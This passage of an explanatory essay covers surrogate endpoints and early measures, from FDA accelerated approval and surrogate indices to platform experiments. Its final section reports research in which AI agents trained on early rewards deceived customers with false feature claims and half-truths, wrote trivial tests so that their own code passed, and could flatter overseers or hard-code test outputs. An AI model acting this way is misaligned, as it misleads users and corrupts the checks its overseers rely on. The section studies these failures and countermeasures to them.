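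Some of those nine may still help patients. In many cancer trials, patients in the control group can switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides part of its effect on survival. The seven drugs with unfinished trials also lower the success rate. Without them, about half of the remaining drugs had shown a benefit.

Early counts of confirmed drugs can mislead in the other direction, because good results tend to come first. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that drugs with a survival benefit took a median of 2.2 years to reach full approval, versus 3.7 years for the others. Someone who looked only at the trials finished within three years would overestimate how often these drugs work.

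### A cancer drug withdrawn in 2026

In 2020, the FDA gave the cancer drug Tazverik accelerated approval for a rare sarcoma and for follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer, based on evidence that it shrank tumours. In one of the early studies, tumours disappeared in 1.6% of patients and shrank substantially in another 13% (OncLive, 2026).

Doctors already knew that Tazverik could cause new cancers, which had appeared in 1.7% of patients. In the confirmatory trial, the rate of new blood cancers rose above 5% over a median treatment time of about 16 months, according to the FDA. The manufacturer reported the problem in March 2026 and took the drug off the market. The FDA formally withdrew its approval for all uses on 22 June, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Pulls Approval of TAZVERIK Cancer Drug*.

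Tumour shrinkage could not have revealed this harm, because it measures only the drug's intended effect. Patients could get Tazverik for about six years before the larger confirmatory trial revealed the risk, but the drug was off the market within days of the manufacturer's report.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed 15 people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other organisations. The interviewees generally accepted that some of these drugs will fail, and saw prompt withdrawal as a success for the policy. This view is reasonable, because a policy under which every drug later proved useful would probably be keeping other good drugs from patients for too long. But it depends on companies finishing their trials and the FDA acting on the results.

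### Reforms since 2022

By 2022, 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had passed the trials' original completion dates. *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says some trials had not enrolled any patients more than a year after approval. The FDA had also angered many experts in 2021 by approving the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm because it removed a protein from the brain, after the agency's own advisers had found the evidence of benefit to patients too weak.

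In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must also report progress every 180 days, and the FDA can withdraw a drug through a faster procedure. Withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, took 30 months under the old rules. The first contested withdrawal under the new rules, that of the cancer drug Pepaxto, took seven months.

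Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the average time from accelerated approval to withdrawal of a cancer drug fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. Some of this drop may be due to censoring. If the analysis grouped drugs by approval date, a drug approved in 2020 could not yet have taken nine years to be withdrawn. But withdrawals have also become more frequent, with six cancer approvals withdrawn between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then.

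The FDA still has some freedom in applying the rules. Under its draft *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a trial generally counts as having started only if patients are already enrolling. Yet in September 2025 the FDA approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that affects fewer than 150 living Americans, and allowed the company to start enrolling patients for the confirmatory trial in early 2026. With so few patients, strict rules could mean that no company develops a drug.

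As of May 2026, the FDA had still not finalised its broader 2024 guidance on accelerated approval (Clinical Leader, 2026). In December, the agency also got its second new acting commissioner since May (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

The reforms do not address a large part of the problem. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a 2026 study of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades, in which most approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints. A company with a regular approval does not have to run the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval requires, so in those cases nobody may ever find out whether patients live longer.

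### What carries over to AI agents

Prentice's fourth condition needs little change to apply to agents. A company that wants to judge two agents by an early score should check whether work with the same score turns out equally well later, whichever agent did it. The two loan agents in the opening example failed this test, because one agent's approved loans turned out well more often than the other's.

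Companies can also compare effects across trials. Each time a company upgrades an agent, it can randomly assign tasks to the old and new versions and later compare the change in the early measure with the change in the outcome. The Chinese lender's upgrades provide two such comparisons. Neither showed that more promises to pay meant more money in the long run, but two comparisons are far too few for a reliable estimate.

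Companies have some advantages over drug researchers. They can run an agent again on the same task, read a log of what it did, and withdraw it from every user in a day.

Drug researchers have an advantage because a drug stays the same. Flecainide is the same molecule today as it was in 1987, so the results of CAST still apply to it. A company may have replaced an agent by the time the results for it arrive, but they could still help the company decide whether to trust the same early measure for the next agent.

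Agents also differ from drugs in that developers can train an agent to raise the score they use to judge it. The score may then stop predicting the outcome, even if it was a reliable predictor before. Drug companies may favour molecules that do well on a surrogate, but a molecule doesn't act differently because doctors are measuring a patient's heartbeat.

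## Predicting long-run effects from short-run measures

The trials of heart and cancer drugs each relied on a single surrogate. A company that delegates work to an agent usually has several early measures, and they may disagree. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine them into one prediction of the late outcome. Many technology companies now use this method because they run thousands of experiments a year and can rarely wait months for each result.

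### How the index works

The method needs two datasets. The older one contains the early measures and the late outcome for many people. The newer one comes from an experiment that has just begun, so it records the early measures and who received which treatment, but not the late outcome.

In an invented example, a software company wants to know whether an AI agent can replace the staff who help new customers get started. It randomly assigns 1,000 new customers to the agent and 1,000 to the staff. The late outcome is whether a customer renews after a year. After one month, the company knows only whether each customer uses the software every week and whether they have complained.

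The company uses its records of past customers to work out what share renewed in each of the four possible situations. It then assigns each customer in the experiment the rate for their situation as a prediction, and compares the average prediction in the two groups.

| Situation after one month | Past customers who renewed | New customers helped by staff | New customers helped by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
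| Active, no complaint | 90% | 500 | 560 |
| Active, complaint | 70% | 100 | 140 |
| Inactive, no complaint | 50% | 300 | 180 |
| Inactive, complaint | 30% | 100 | 120 |
| Predicted renewals | | 700 (70.0%) | 728 (72.8%) |

The agent's customers are more active but also complain more. The index weighs activity against complaints and predicts that the agent will raise renewals by 2.8 percentage points.

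In symbols, let S be the early measures and Y the late outcome. The surrogate index m(s) is the average of Y among past customers whose early measures were s. The estimated effect of the agent is

average of m(S) in the agent group − average of m(S) in the staff group.

If the index is a weighted sum, the calculation is even simpler. In the table, being active adds 40 points to the predicted renewal rate and a complaint subtracts 20. The agent raises the share of active customers by 10 points and the share who complain by 6, so the effect on the predicted renewal rate is 0.40 × 10 − 0.20 × 6 = 2.8 points. With many early measures, a regression estimates the weights. Athey and colleagues also include facts from before the experiment, such as a person's age or past earnings.

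The prediction has a smaller margin of error than a count of actual renewals would. Its 95% confidence interval is about 1.9 points either way, ignoring any error in the past renewal rates. If the company waited a year and counted renewals, the interval would be about 4 points either way, because some customers go bankrupt or change their plans for reasons unrelated to the first month. The index leaves out this random variation, which is an advantage if the index is right on average but also makes a wrong prediction look more certain.

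### Three assumptions

The index is correct on average if three assumptions hold. One is that the two groups were alike at the start, apart from differences the researchers can measure and adjust for. Random assignment satisfies this assumption, but letting staff pass their easiest customers to the agent would violate it.

Another assumption, surrogacy, applies Prentice's fourth condition to the whole set of early measures. Customers with the same early measures after a month must be equally likely to renew, whoever helped them. Suppose the agent sends reminders that get customers to log in every week, so some of its active customers have little use for the software. If its active customers renew at a rate 6 points lower than past active customers did, only 68.6% of the agent's group will renew. That is 1.4 points lower than the staff's rate, although the index predicted a rate 2.8 points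 higher.

Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were probably interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A misleading advertisement can attract just as many clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, should reduce the error. In general, surrogacy becomes more plausible with more early measures, because they cover more of the ways a treatment can affect the outcome.

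The remaining assumption is comparability, that the early measures predict the late outcome equally well in the old data and in the experiment. A World Bank blog post gives the example of a job-training trial in Guatemala in which researchers use Mexican records to estimate how early employment relates to later employment. That relationship may differ between the two countries. The hiring models that worked at one Mexican firm but did no better than chance at another had the same problem.

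Some differences between the two sets of data are harmless. If all the software company's new customers were 10 points less likely to renew than past ones, the predictions for both groups would be 10 points too high and the difference between them would still be 2.8 points. But if being active raised new customers' renewal rate by only 20 points instead of 40, the true difference would be 0.8 points.

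The company can guarantee the first assumption by assigning customers at random. It can't test surrogacy or comparability until it knows the late outcomes of people in an experiment.

### Nine years of job-training records

Athey and colleagues tested the method on an experiment whose long-run outcome they already knew. In the late 1980s, a California programme called GAIN (Greater Avenues for Independence) helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial in Riverside compared 4,405 participants with 1,040 people who could not use the programme's additional services. Participants' average employment rate over the next nine years was 6.4 percentage points higher.

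The researchers set aside the later Riverside records and tried to predict that figure from the first few quarters. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, using early employment, earnings and welfare payments to predict employment over the full nine years.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
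|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

Someone who assumed after six quarters that the effect would stay the same would have overestimated the long-run effect by more than 80%, because participants' advantage later shrank. The index predicted the long-run effect almost exactly, seven and a half years before the final data arrived. It did so even though Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other places emphasized training more.

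The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so a sixth of the outcome was already known. This overlap doesn't explain the prediction's accuracy, because the table implies that for the remaining 30 quarters alone, the predicted effect was about 5.0 points and the actual effect was about 5.3.

The prediction depended heavily on how many quarters of data the index used. After one quarter, the index predicted an effect of 1.1 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 1.7), far below the true value. A researcher at the time could not have known that one quarter was too few and six were enough. She could have checked whether the prediction stabilized as more data came in, but a stable prediction can still be wrong.

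Because they had the full records, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. Surrogacy held up well with six quarters of data, but comparability did not. The employment rate in Riverside was about 1.1 percentage points lower than among people elsewhere with similar early records. The index may still have been accurate because a gap that is the same for participants and non-participants cancels out when the two groups are compared.

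Athey and colleagues also calculated the range of effects consistent with the six quarters of data when each assumption was dropped. Without comparability, the effect could be anywhere from −7.6 to 19.4 points, and without surrogacy, anywhere from −18.6 to 12.4. So even the direction of the estimated effect depended on assumptions that the early data could not confirm. They therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched the long-run results of several experiments of the same kind, from which someone evaluating a new job-training programme could choose.

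### Hidden common causes

An index that works for one training programme can fail for another. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) ran a similar test on Job Corps, which trains disadvantaged young Americans. The programme raised weekly earnings in the fourth year by $15.30, but an index based on earnings and employment in the second and third years predicted only $7.05. The researchers made their two data sets by randomly splitting one trial, so a lack of comparability between them can't explain the gap.

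The index's predictions of later earnings were too low for Job Corps trainees, and Hung and Chen blame a hidden common cause. More able people tend to earn more both early and late, so low early earnings usually predict low later earnings. But the trainees also earned less at first because they were in training instead of at work. The index treats low earnings due to training the same as low earnings due to low ability.

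Their correction uses whether a person had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language, both of which may indirectly reflect ability. Adding these facts to the ordinary index hardly helped, raising the estimate to $7.30. Hung and Chen instead used them to estimate how early earnings would relate to later earnings among equally able people, which gave $16.43, close to the true value.

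The 95% confidence interval runs from about $1 to $32, so the close match is partly luck. The method also assumes that the certificate is related to early earnings only through ability and the other characteristics the researchers measured. That is doubtful, because employers may hire people for having the certificate.

Hidden causes can also make an index too optimistic. People with a lot of free time use an online service more this week and are more likely to be using it next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an index may then overestimate the long-run benefit of a change that increases use. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, the index predicts a gain but the company loses customers.

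### Many noisy measures

Early measures can also be too noisy. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) considers a company that cares about something it can't observe directly, such as customer satisfaction, and has to rely on clicks, visits and purchases. Each of these varies for many reasons besides satisfaction, and this noise pushes the estimated effect towards zero.

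Using more measures reduces the problem. In the simplest case, where k measures are equally good and have independent errors, the index recovers k/(k + r) of the true effect. Here r is the variance of each measure's noise divided by the variance of satisfaction itself. When r = 1, one measure recovers half of the effect, four recover 80% and nine recover 90%. Nine measures that share the same error would do no better than one. Errors can be shared when, for example, a customer in a bad mood gives low marks on every survey question.

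Lal and colleagues recommend ridge regression, which keeps all the measures but reduces their weights, instead of picking the few that look most predictive. In simulations with several hidden causes, ridge regression came closest to the true effect and picking the top ten measures did worst. They also tried it on the GAIN data with a harder target, employment in the ninth year alone. The predictions improved as they added more quarters and more kinds of measure.

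### Two weeks or two months at Netflix

Job-training trials are rare, but online companies can check an index against hundreds of experiments. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 experiments in which Netflix compared 1,098 new versions of its software for personalising what each member sees with the existing version. They tested whether Netflix would make the same decisions after 14 days as after 63 if it launched every version that brought a statistically significant improvement.

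Their index was simple. It predicted a measure's average over 63 days from the same measure on each of the first 14 days. The decisions agreed about 95% of the time. Of the versions the index would have launched, 79% also passed at 63 days, and the index found 65% of all the versions that passed at 63 days. Together these percentages imply roughly the following counts:

| | Launch after 63 days | Don't launch after 63 days |
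|---|---|---|
| Launch after 14 days | 68 | 18 |
| Don't launch after 14 days | 37 | 975 |

Most new versions made no detectable difference, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the 63-day decisions about 90% of the time, not far below the index's 95%. The index missed about a third of the successful versions, but its mistaken launches were fairly harmless, since none of those versions was significantly worse than the existing one at 63 days.

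Zhang and colleagues argue that the faster test is still the better choice. Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to find as many good versions with an index that misses 35% of them. Two-week tests could free enough capacity to run up to four times as many experiments. The argument is strong for a company with many ideas to test and low costs per test.

The comparison also favours the index because the early and late results overlap (the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average) and because 63 days is still a short time. The study can't show whether a change that pleases members for two months will keep them for two years.

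### Changes whose effects reverse

In *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities describe their experience with this problem. At a day-long workshop, they largely agreed that a change rarely helps in the short run but harms in the long run, or the reverse. They also agreed that the early value of an outcome is hard to beat as a predictor of its later value. For example, a company that cares about how many people use its service in six months should first look at how many use it this week.

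The experts cite Microsoft, whose researchers could not find a single experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. This standard is demanding because a reversal counts only if both effects are large enough to detect. The experts also acknowledge that systematic evidence is scarce. Companies tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very good or very bad, so they have few long-run results for clearly harmful changes.

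Most of the known reversals involve the quality of what people see. The table's results on Facebook's quality signals and YouTube's tabloid-style videos come from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The other two results come from Sigerson and colleagues.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking for a random group of users | Users saw about 0.4% more items after one month | Users were less active after two years |
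| YouTube gave tabloid-style videos a lower ranking | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Users spent less time on the service | Users spent more time on it after a year |
| Bing deliberately gave worse search results | Users put more effort into rewording their searches | Users came back less often |

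Facebook's quality signals pushed down clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. Without these signals, people at first looked at more items, so a company that stopped the experiment after a month would have concluded that the signals reduced activity. The Bing result has a similar explanation. People who can't find an answer search again, so the number of searches can rise because the service has got worse.

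The workshop's other examples of reversals are games that push players to spend so much that they leave, and some pricing experiments. In these cases the short-run gain comes from using up customers' goodwill or from counting an unrepresentative set of sales.

### Effects that keep growing

Even if an effect keeps its direction, its size can change enough to alter a decision. The music service Pandora ran an experiment with almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016, randomly assigning some of them to nine levels of advertising. Listeners at the highest level heard more than twice as many advertisements as those at the lowest. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that listeners were three times as sensitive to advertising over 21 months as a one-month experiment would have suggested. A company relying on one month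 of results would have correctly concluded that advertisements drive listeners away, but would probably have played too many.

Goli and colleagues also estimated the effects as if there had been no experiment, using several standard methods for ordinary records. More advertising increased paid subscriptions, because some listeners paid to avoid the advertisements, but these methods suggested that it would reduce them. Ordinary records are misleading here because the number of advertisements a person hears depends partly on who they are and which advertisers want to reach them.

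Like these methods, most surrogate indices rely on ordinary records, so the workshop experts expect them to be biased. Two companies nevertheless reported that their indices usually led to the right launch decisions. The experts prefer to learn from past experiments when a company has enough of them.

An outcome's early value can also be a poor predictor of its long-run value. Some outcomes, such as booking a holiday, happen too rarely to measure in a short experiment. Revenue can mislead because a company can often raise it temporarily in ways that annoy customers. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), targeting customers based on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's usual practice. An index that combined several measures matched the effect on 18-month revenue with one month of data.

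### Learning from past experiments

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for companies that have already run many long experiments. Each past experiment is one data point, made up of its effects during the first 20 days and its effect on day 55. For a new experiment, the method finds the past experiments with the most similar early effects and uses them to predict its effect on day 55. Medical researchers do something similar when they compare a surrogate with survival across many drug trials.

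This method needs past experiments that resemble the new one, but it doesn't need surrogacy. A permanent change to a product keeps affecting customers after the first 20 days, in ways that the early measures may not capture. An index built from ordinary customer records would miss these later effects, but past experiments with permanent changes already include them. On data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, the method predicted better than the competing methods, which were simplified versions of the surrogate index that use only daily averages. The result doesn't show that it would predict better than an index built from individual customers' records.

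Across many experiments, chance can make early effects falsely seem to predict late ones. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic customers, its early and late results will both look good, even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe a simple remedy. They split each experiment randomly in half and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other, because the halves have the same true effect but different chance variation.

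Most companies have too few long experiments to learn an index this way. They need at least as many experiments as there are early measures in the index, and those experiments have to test the same kind of change that the index will be used to evaluate. The workshop experts warn that an index learned from experiments with notifications could be very misleading for changes in ranking.

An index can also stop predicting long-run effects once people try to improve their score on it. One participant gave the example of a company that finds that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, more people will be active on day 7, but their activity will no longer predict whether they stay.

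### Replacing a person with an agent

Nearly all the platform evidence comes from small changes to a product that otherwise stays the same. If Netflix changes how it ranks films, the films and the price do not change, and an hour of viewing probably means about the same in both groups. Replacing a person with an agent can change what an early measure means, as it did with promises to pay at the Chinese lender. Sigerson and colleagues list new products and radical changes among the cases where the early value of the outcome may predict its long-run value poorly.

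The lender's results fit the workshop's claim that reversals are rare, because the AI callers had recovered less money than the humans at every date measured. But the size of the gap changed enormously, and a company needs to know the size as well as the direction to judge whether an agent's lower cost makes up for its worse results. One lender is also far too little evidence for a general rule about agents.

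Mistakes are also more serious for a company that dismisses its debt collectors or recruiters than for Netflix. Netflix can tolerate missing a third of its good ideas because it tests hundreds, and it can undo a bad launch. The company is making one large decision, and it may be unable to hire the same people back.

People may also take a long time to react to an agent. Pandora's listeners took far more than a month to respond fully to a change as simple as extra advertisements. Customers who dislike talking to a machine may wait until their contract ends to leave, and the remaining staff may slowly lose the skills to take over difficult cases. An index built from records of human service would not capture either effect unless the early measures happened to reflect it.

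Updates to an agent make a long experiment harder to interpret. If a company improves its agent every few months, a two-year comparison with human staff measures the combined effect of every version used, including those since replaced. That may be a fair test of the decision to rely on agents, but it doesn't show how well the current version works.

The platform evidence is more relevant to a company that already uses an agent and is choosing between two similar versions. That comparison resembles a typical online experiment, and the results of past upgrades can help predict the effects of the next one. A company replacing its staff with an agent for the first time has no past upgrades to learn from. It can use its old records to see how early measures predict outcomes when people do the work, but it would have to assume that the same relationship holds for the agent.

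## Training agents on rewards that arrive early

A developer training an agent uses an early measure thousands of times, and each use changes how the agent behaves, whereas a company choosing between two agents uses the measure only once. If the measure rewards something the delegator doesn't want, training can produce more and more of it.

Developers shape much of an agent's behaviour through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called a reward, and the training program adjusts the agent so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then scores far more answers than people could read.

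### Why developers use early rewards

Early rewards take little time to collect, because a rater can compare two answers in a few minutes and the developer never has to contact her again. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve users' well-being, accepts that ratings from a single conversation are easy to collect and optimise, but objects that they favour answers that please people at the time, even at the expense of later outcomes.

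Training also needs new rewards in every round, because each adjustment changes the agent's behaviour a little and the developer has to score the new behaviour. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting agent in 33 rounds of 512 attempts each. If the rewards for each round had taken a year to arrive, the training would have lasted 33 years.

Late rewards are also hard to credit to particular actions. If a borrower pays nine months after the first call, the reason may be something the agent said on day 2 or day 200, or nothing it said. Many training programs therefore include a critic, which predicts the eventual reward from the situation the agent has reached. The program judges each action by how much the prediction changes after it.

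In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested such critics on simulated household and shopping tasks. They tried different actions from the same point, finished the task several times after each one, and checked whether the critic had ranked the actions correctly. The critic's rankings were close to chance for decisions far from the end of the task. They got better results with a critic that also predicts the probability of eventual success. An action that raises this probability from 40% to 55% receives a credit of 0.15. The method raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points.

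The researchers could replay these tasks because they take little time despite having many steps, but nobody can replay a borrower's year to see how a different first call would have changed the outcome.

### What optimisation does to a proxy

A proxy is a reward that stands in for the outcome the developer cares about. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, such as a bonus for sounding cheerful. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and the error has a standard deviation of √3 (about 1.7) points, the score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 3) = 2 points and a correlation of 0.5 with quality.

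If the agent writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, assuming normal distributions. The expected gain in quality is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 standard deviations. The winning score is 5 points above average, but only 1.25 of those points are quality and the other 3.75 are error. The customer still gets a better answer. Choosing from 10,000 answers instead of 100 would increase the gain in quality only to about 1.9 points.

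This calculation assumes that the agent can't influence the error. Suppose the agent picks up a habit during training, such as playing down a product's faults, that adds 3 points to the error and takes 2 points off the quality. The habit raises the score by 1 point, so training reinforces it. Once every answer includes the habit, the highest-scoring of 100 answers scores 6 points higher than the untrained agent's average answer, but its quality is 0.75 points lower, which leaves the customer worse off.

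The habit lowers the quality of all the new answers equally, so the correlation between their scores and their quality would still be 0.5. A developer who checked only whether highly rated answers were better than poorly rated ones would find nothing wrong. She would have to compare outcomes before and after training, much as drug researchers have to compare treatments as well as patients.

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) blames cheating, overconfidence and flattery in current models on training with narrow measures such as user approval and task completion. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, but simplicity alone is not enough. A promise to pay is a very simple measure, yet the Chinese lender's upgrades produced more promises without bringing in more money in the long run.

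### A shopping assistant trained on ratings

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect directly by training shopping assistants on either early or late ratings. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three products to choose from. The assistant can see a table of the products' features, with some entries blank. The customer can't see the table and has to ask the assistant.

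The researchers scored each purchase by its utility to the customer:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the feature she needs
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid

For example, a customer who pays $1,850 for an 8K television when another one costs $1,500 gets 1,500/1,850, or about 0.81.

The assistants were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and provided the ratings. In one version of the training, the customer compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In the other, which the researchers call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer decided what to buy and found out whether the product had the feature before comparing the conversations.

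Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered utility. On a scale from −1 to 1, the Llama-2 assistant ended with an average rating of 0.97 and an average utility of −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of its customers must have bought a product without the feature they needed, which was worse for them than buying nothing. The assistant trained on later ratings had a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher average utility, 0.18.

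These figures come from a training method in which the assistant keeps producing new answers for a reward model to score. Immediate ratings did less damage with a method that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, where utility fell to −0.51. That fits the arithmetic above, because an assistant that keeps trying new answers has more chances to find ones the reward model overrates.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned 200 people to one of two Llama-3 assistants. Participants chatted with the assistant, decided whether to buy a product, and then rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their needs, everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

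| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first rating would have seen no meaningful difference between the assistants. The same rating also meant different things for the two assistants. People who gave a high first rating to the assistant trained on later ratings tended to have made a good purchase, but the researchers found no significant relationship for the other assistant. Here, training caused another failure of Prentice's fourth condition.

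The participants saw prepared answers to only ten shopping problems, so the human study is better evidence that the two assistants differed on those ten than that they would differ as much on others. The simulated tests covered 1,200 problems, and the researchers got similar results with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

### Why an imperfect simulation can help

A simulated outcome is also a proxy and can be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that it is a better reward because nothing the assistant says can change the simulation's errors. A customer who rates the assistant right after the chat has to guess how good the product is, and the assistant can raise her guess by lying. The simulation determines how the purchase turns out without using the chat, so lying doesn't improve the result.

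To test the argument, the researchers used the assistant's own, much weaker model to simulate the outcomes instead of the large model. The simulations became less accurate, but the trained assistant still achieved a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large model.

The argument doesn't cover errors in the simulation from the start. If the simulation wrongly treated every extended warranty as useful, an assistant would earn higher rewards by selling warranties to everyone, without having to deceive anybody.

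Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much a rater can miss by not looking past the end of a simulation. If each month counts for 90% as much as the month before, a simulation of n months leaves out at most 0.9ⁿ of the largest possible difference between two answers. That is 28% for a one-year simulation and 8% for a two-year simulation. The limit doesn't cover mistakes within the simulated months.

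The shopping task was also a favourable test, because a missing feature is a latent fault, which anyone with the product table could find on the day of the sale. A simulation would have to guess an open outcome, such as whether the customer will still like her television in three years. Both assistants were small, old models even by the standards of 2025, so the effect size may be quite different in current models.

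### False claims and half-truths

A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined how the assistants trained on immediate ratings misled customers. When the table showed that a product lacked the desired feature, the original Llama-3 model claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases. After training, it did so in 67.9%. When the table was blank, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% of cases.

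The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions and used the probability of each answer to estimate what the model took to be true. The accuracy of these estimates fell much less than their agreement with what the assistant told customers, so the assistant had not simply become worse at telling what was true. A developer may therefore be able to detect the problem by comparing a model's answers to neutral questions with its claims to customers.

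Half-truths, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk, also became more harmful. A misleading half-truth in an answer was associated with a utility about 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower afterwards. False or unsupported claims were about as harmful as before. Checking each sentence for accuracy would therefore miss much of the damage.

All these misleading habits increased much less in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios outside shopping. Another language model did the labelling. It usually agreed with the majority of human raters, but the raters often disagreed with each other about what counted as misleading.

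Developers could also ask real users to give their opinion again once they know how things turned out, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes. That would avoid the errors of a simulation, but developers would again have to wait for the outcomes, and some users would probably not answer, as in the first Nairobi study.

### Strategies that span several steps

Rewarding later results creates a different danger. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to take an early step only because it makes a later reward easier to get. The more steps between the action and the reward, the harder it is for a human to see what the agent is doing.

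*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a two-step programming task. The agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, first read a problem description and wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the expected output. Another language model rewarded it for valid, correct tests, regardless of how well they covered the problem. The agent then wrote the program and earned a second reward based on how many of its own tests the program passed.

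With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. For example, if the task is to recognise prime numbers and all ten tests use even numbers greater than 2, a program that always answers "no" passes every test. The agent's measured reward rose during training, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each of an agent's steps only on the reward for that step. An overseer, either a person or a program, provides foresight by judging how useful the step is likely to be later. The overseer must not base this judgement on what happened afterwards.

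Here are invented rewards for the two kinds of tests:

| | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Trivial tests | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Ordinary training uses the totals to adjust how the agent writes tests, so it favours trivial tests. MONA uses only the first column, where the two values are equal, so the agent gains nothing by making its tests easier. In the experiment, agents trained with MONA received lower measured rewards but wrote programs that did better on the thorough tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and the result held across ten repetitions.

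The experiment was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. The task also had only two steps, far fewer than most delegated work requires.

MONA can't stop an agent from cheating within a single step. In the same task, the agent could write a program that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. An agent would also earn a higher reward by flattering the overseer in one message. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to detect than plans spread over many steps.

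MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. The developers could safely reward AlphaGo for winning because the rules of Go define winning exactly, but few delegated tasks have such a clear goal.

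For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for future systems whose plans humans can no longer check, and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still describe it as an alternative to improving the overseer. They stress that an agent can learn long plans if the overseer can recognise and forecast their benefits.

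A good overseer is hard to build. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested overseers on a small simulated task. Under the best overseer that had to learn its judgements, the agent never cheated, but it did what the researchers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under a perfect overseer.

### Foresight or hindsight

MONA relies on people or programs to predict how useful a step will be, and the shopping experiment shows that an agent can learn to corrupt such predictions. In their response to Liang and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues treat flattery as a single-step problem, which they would tackle by helping overseers judge better, for example with AI tools. They think it safer to train very capable systems on foresight than on hindsight, because hindsight can reward plans that nobody understands.

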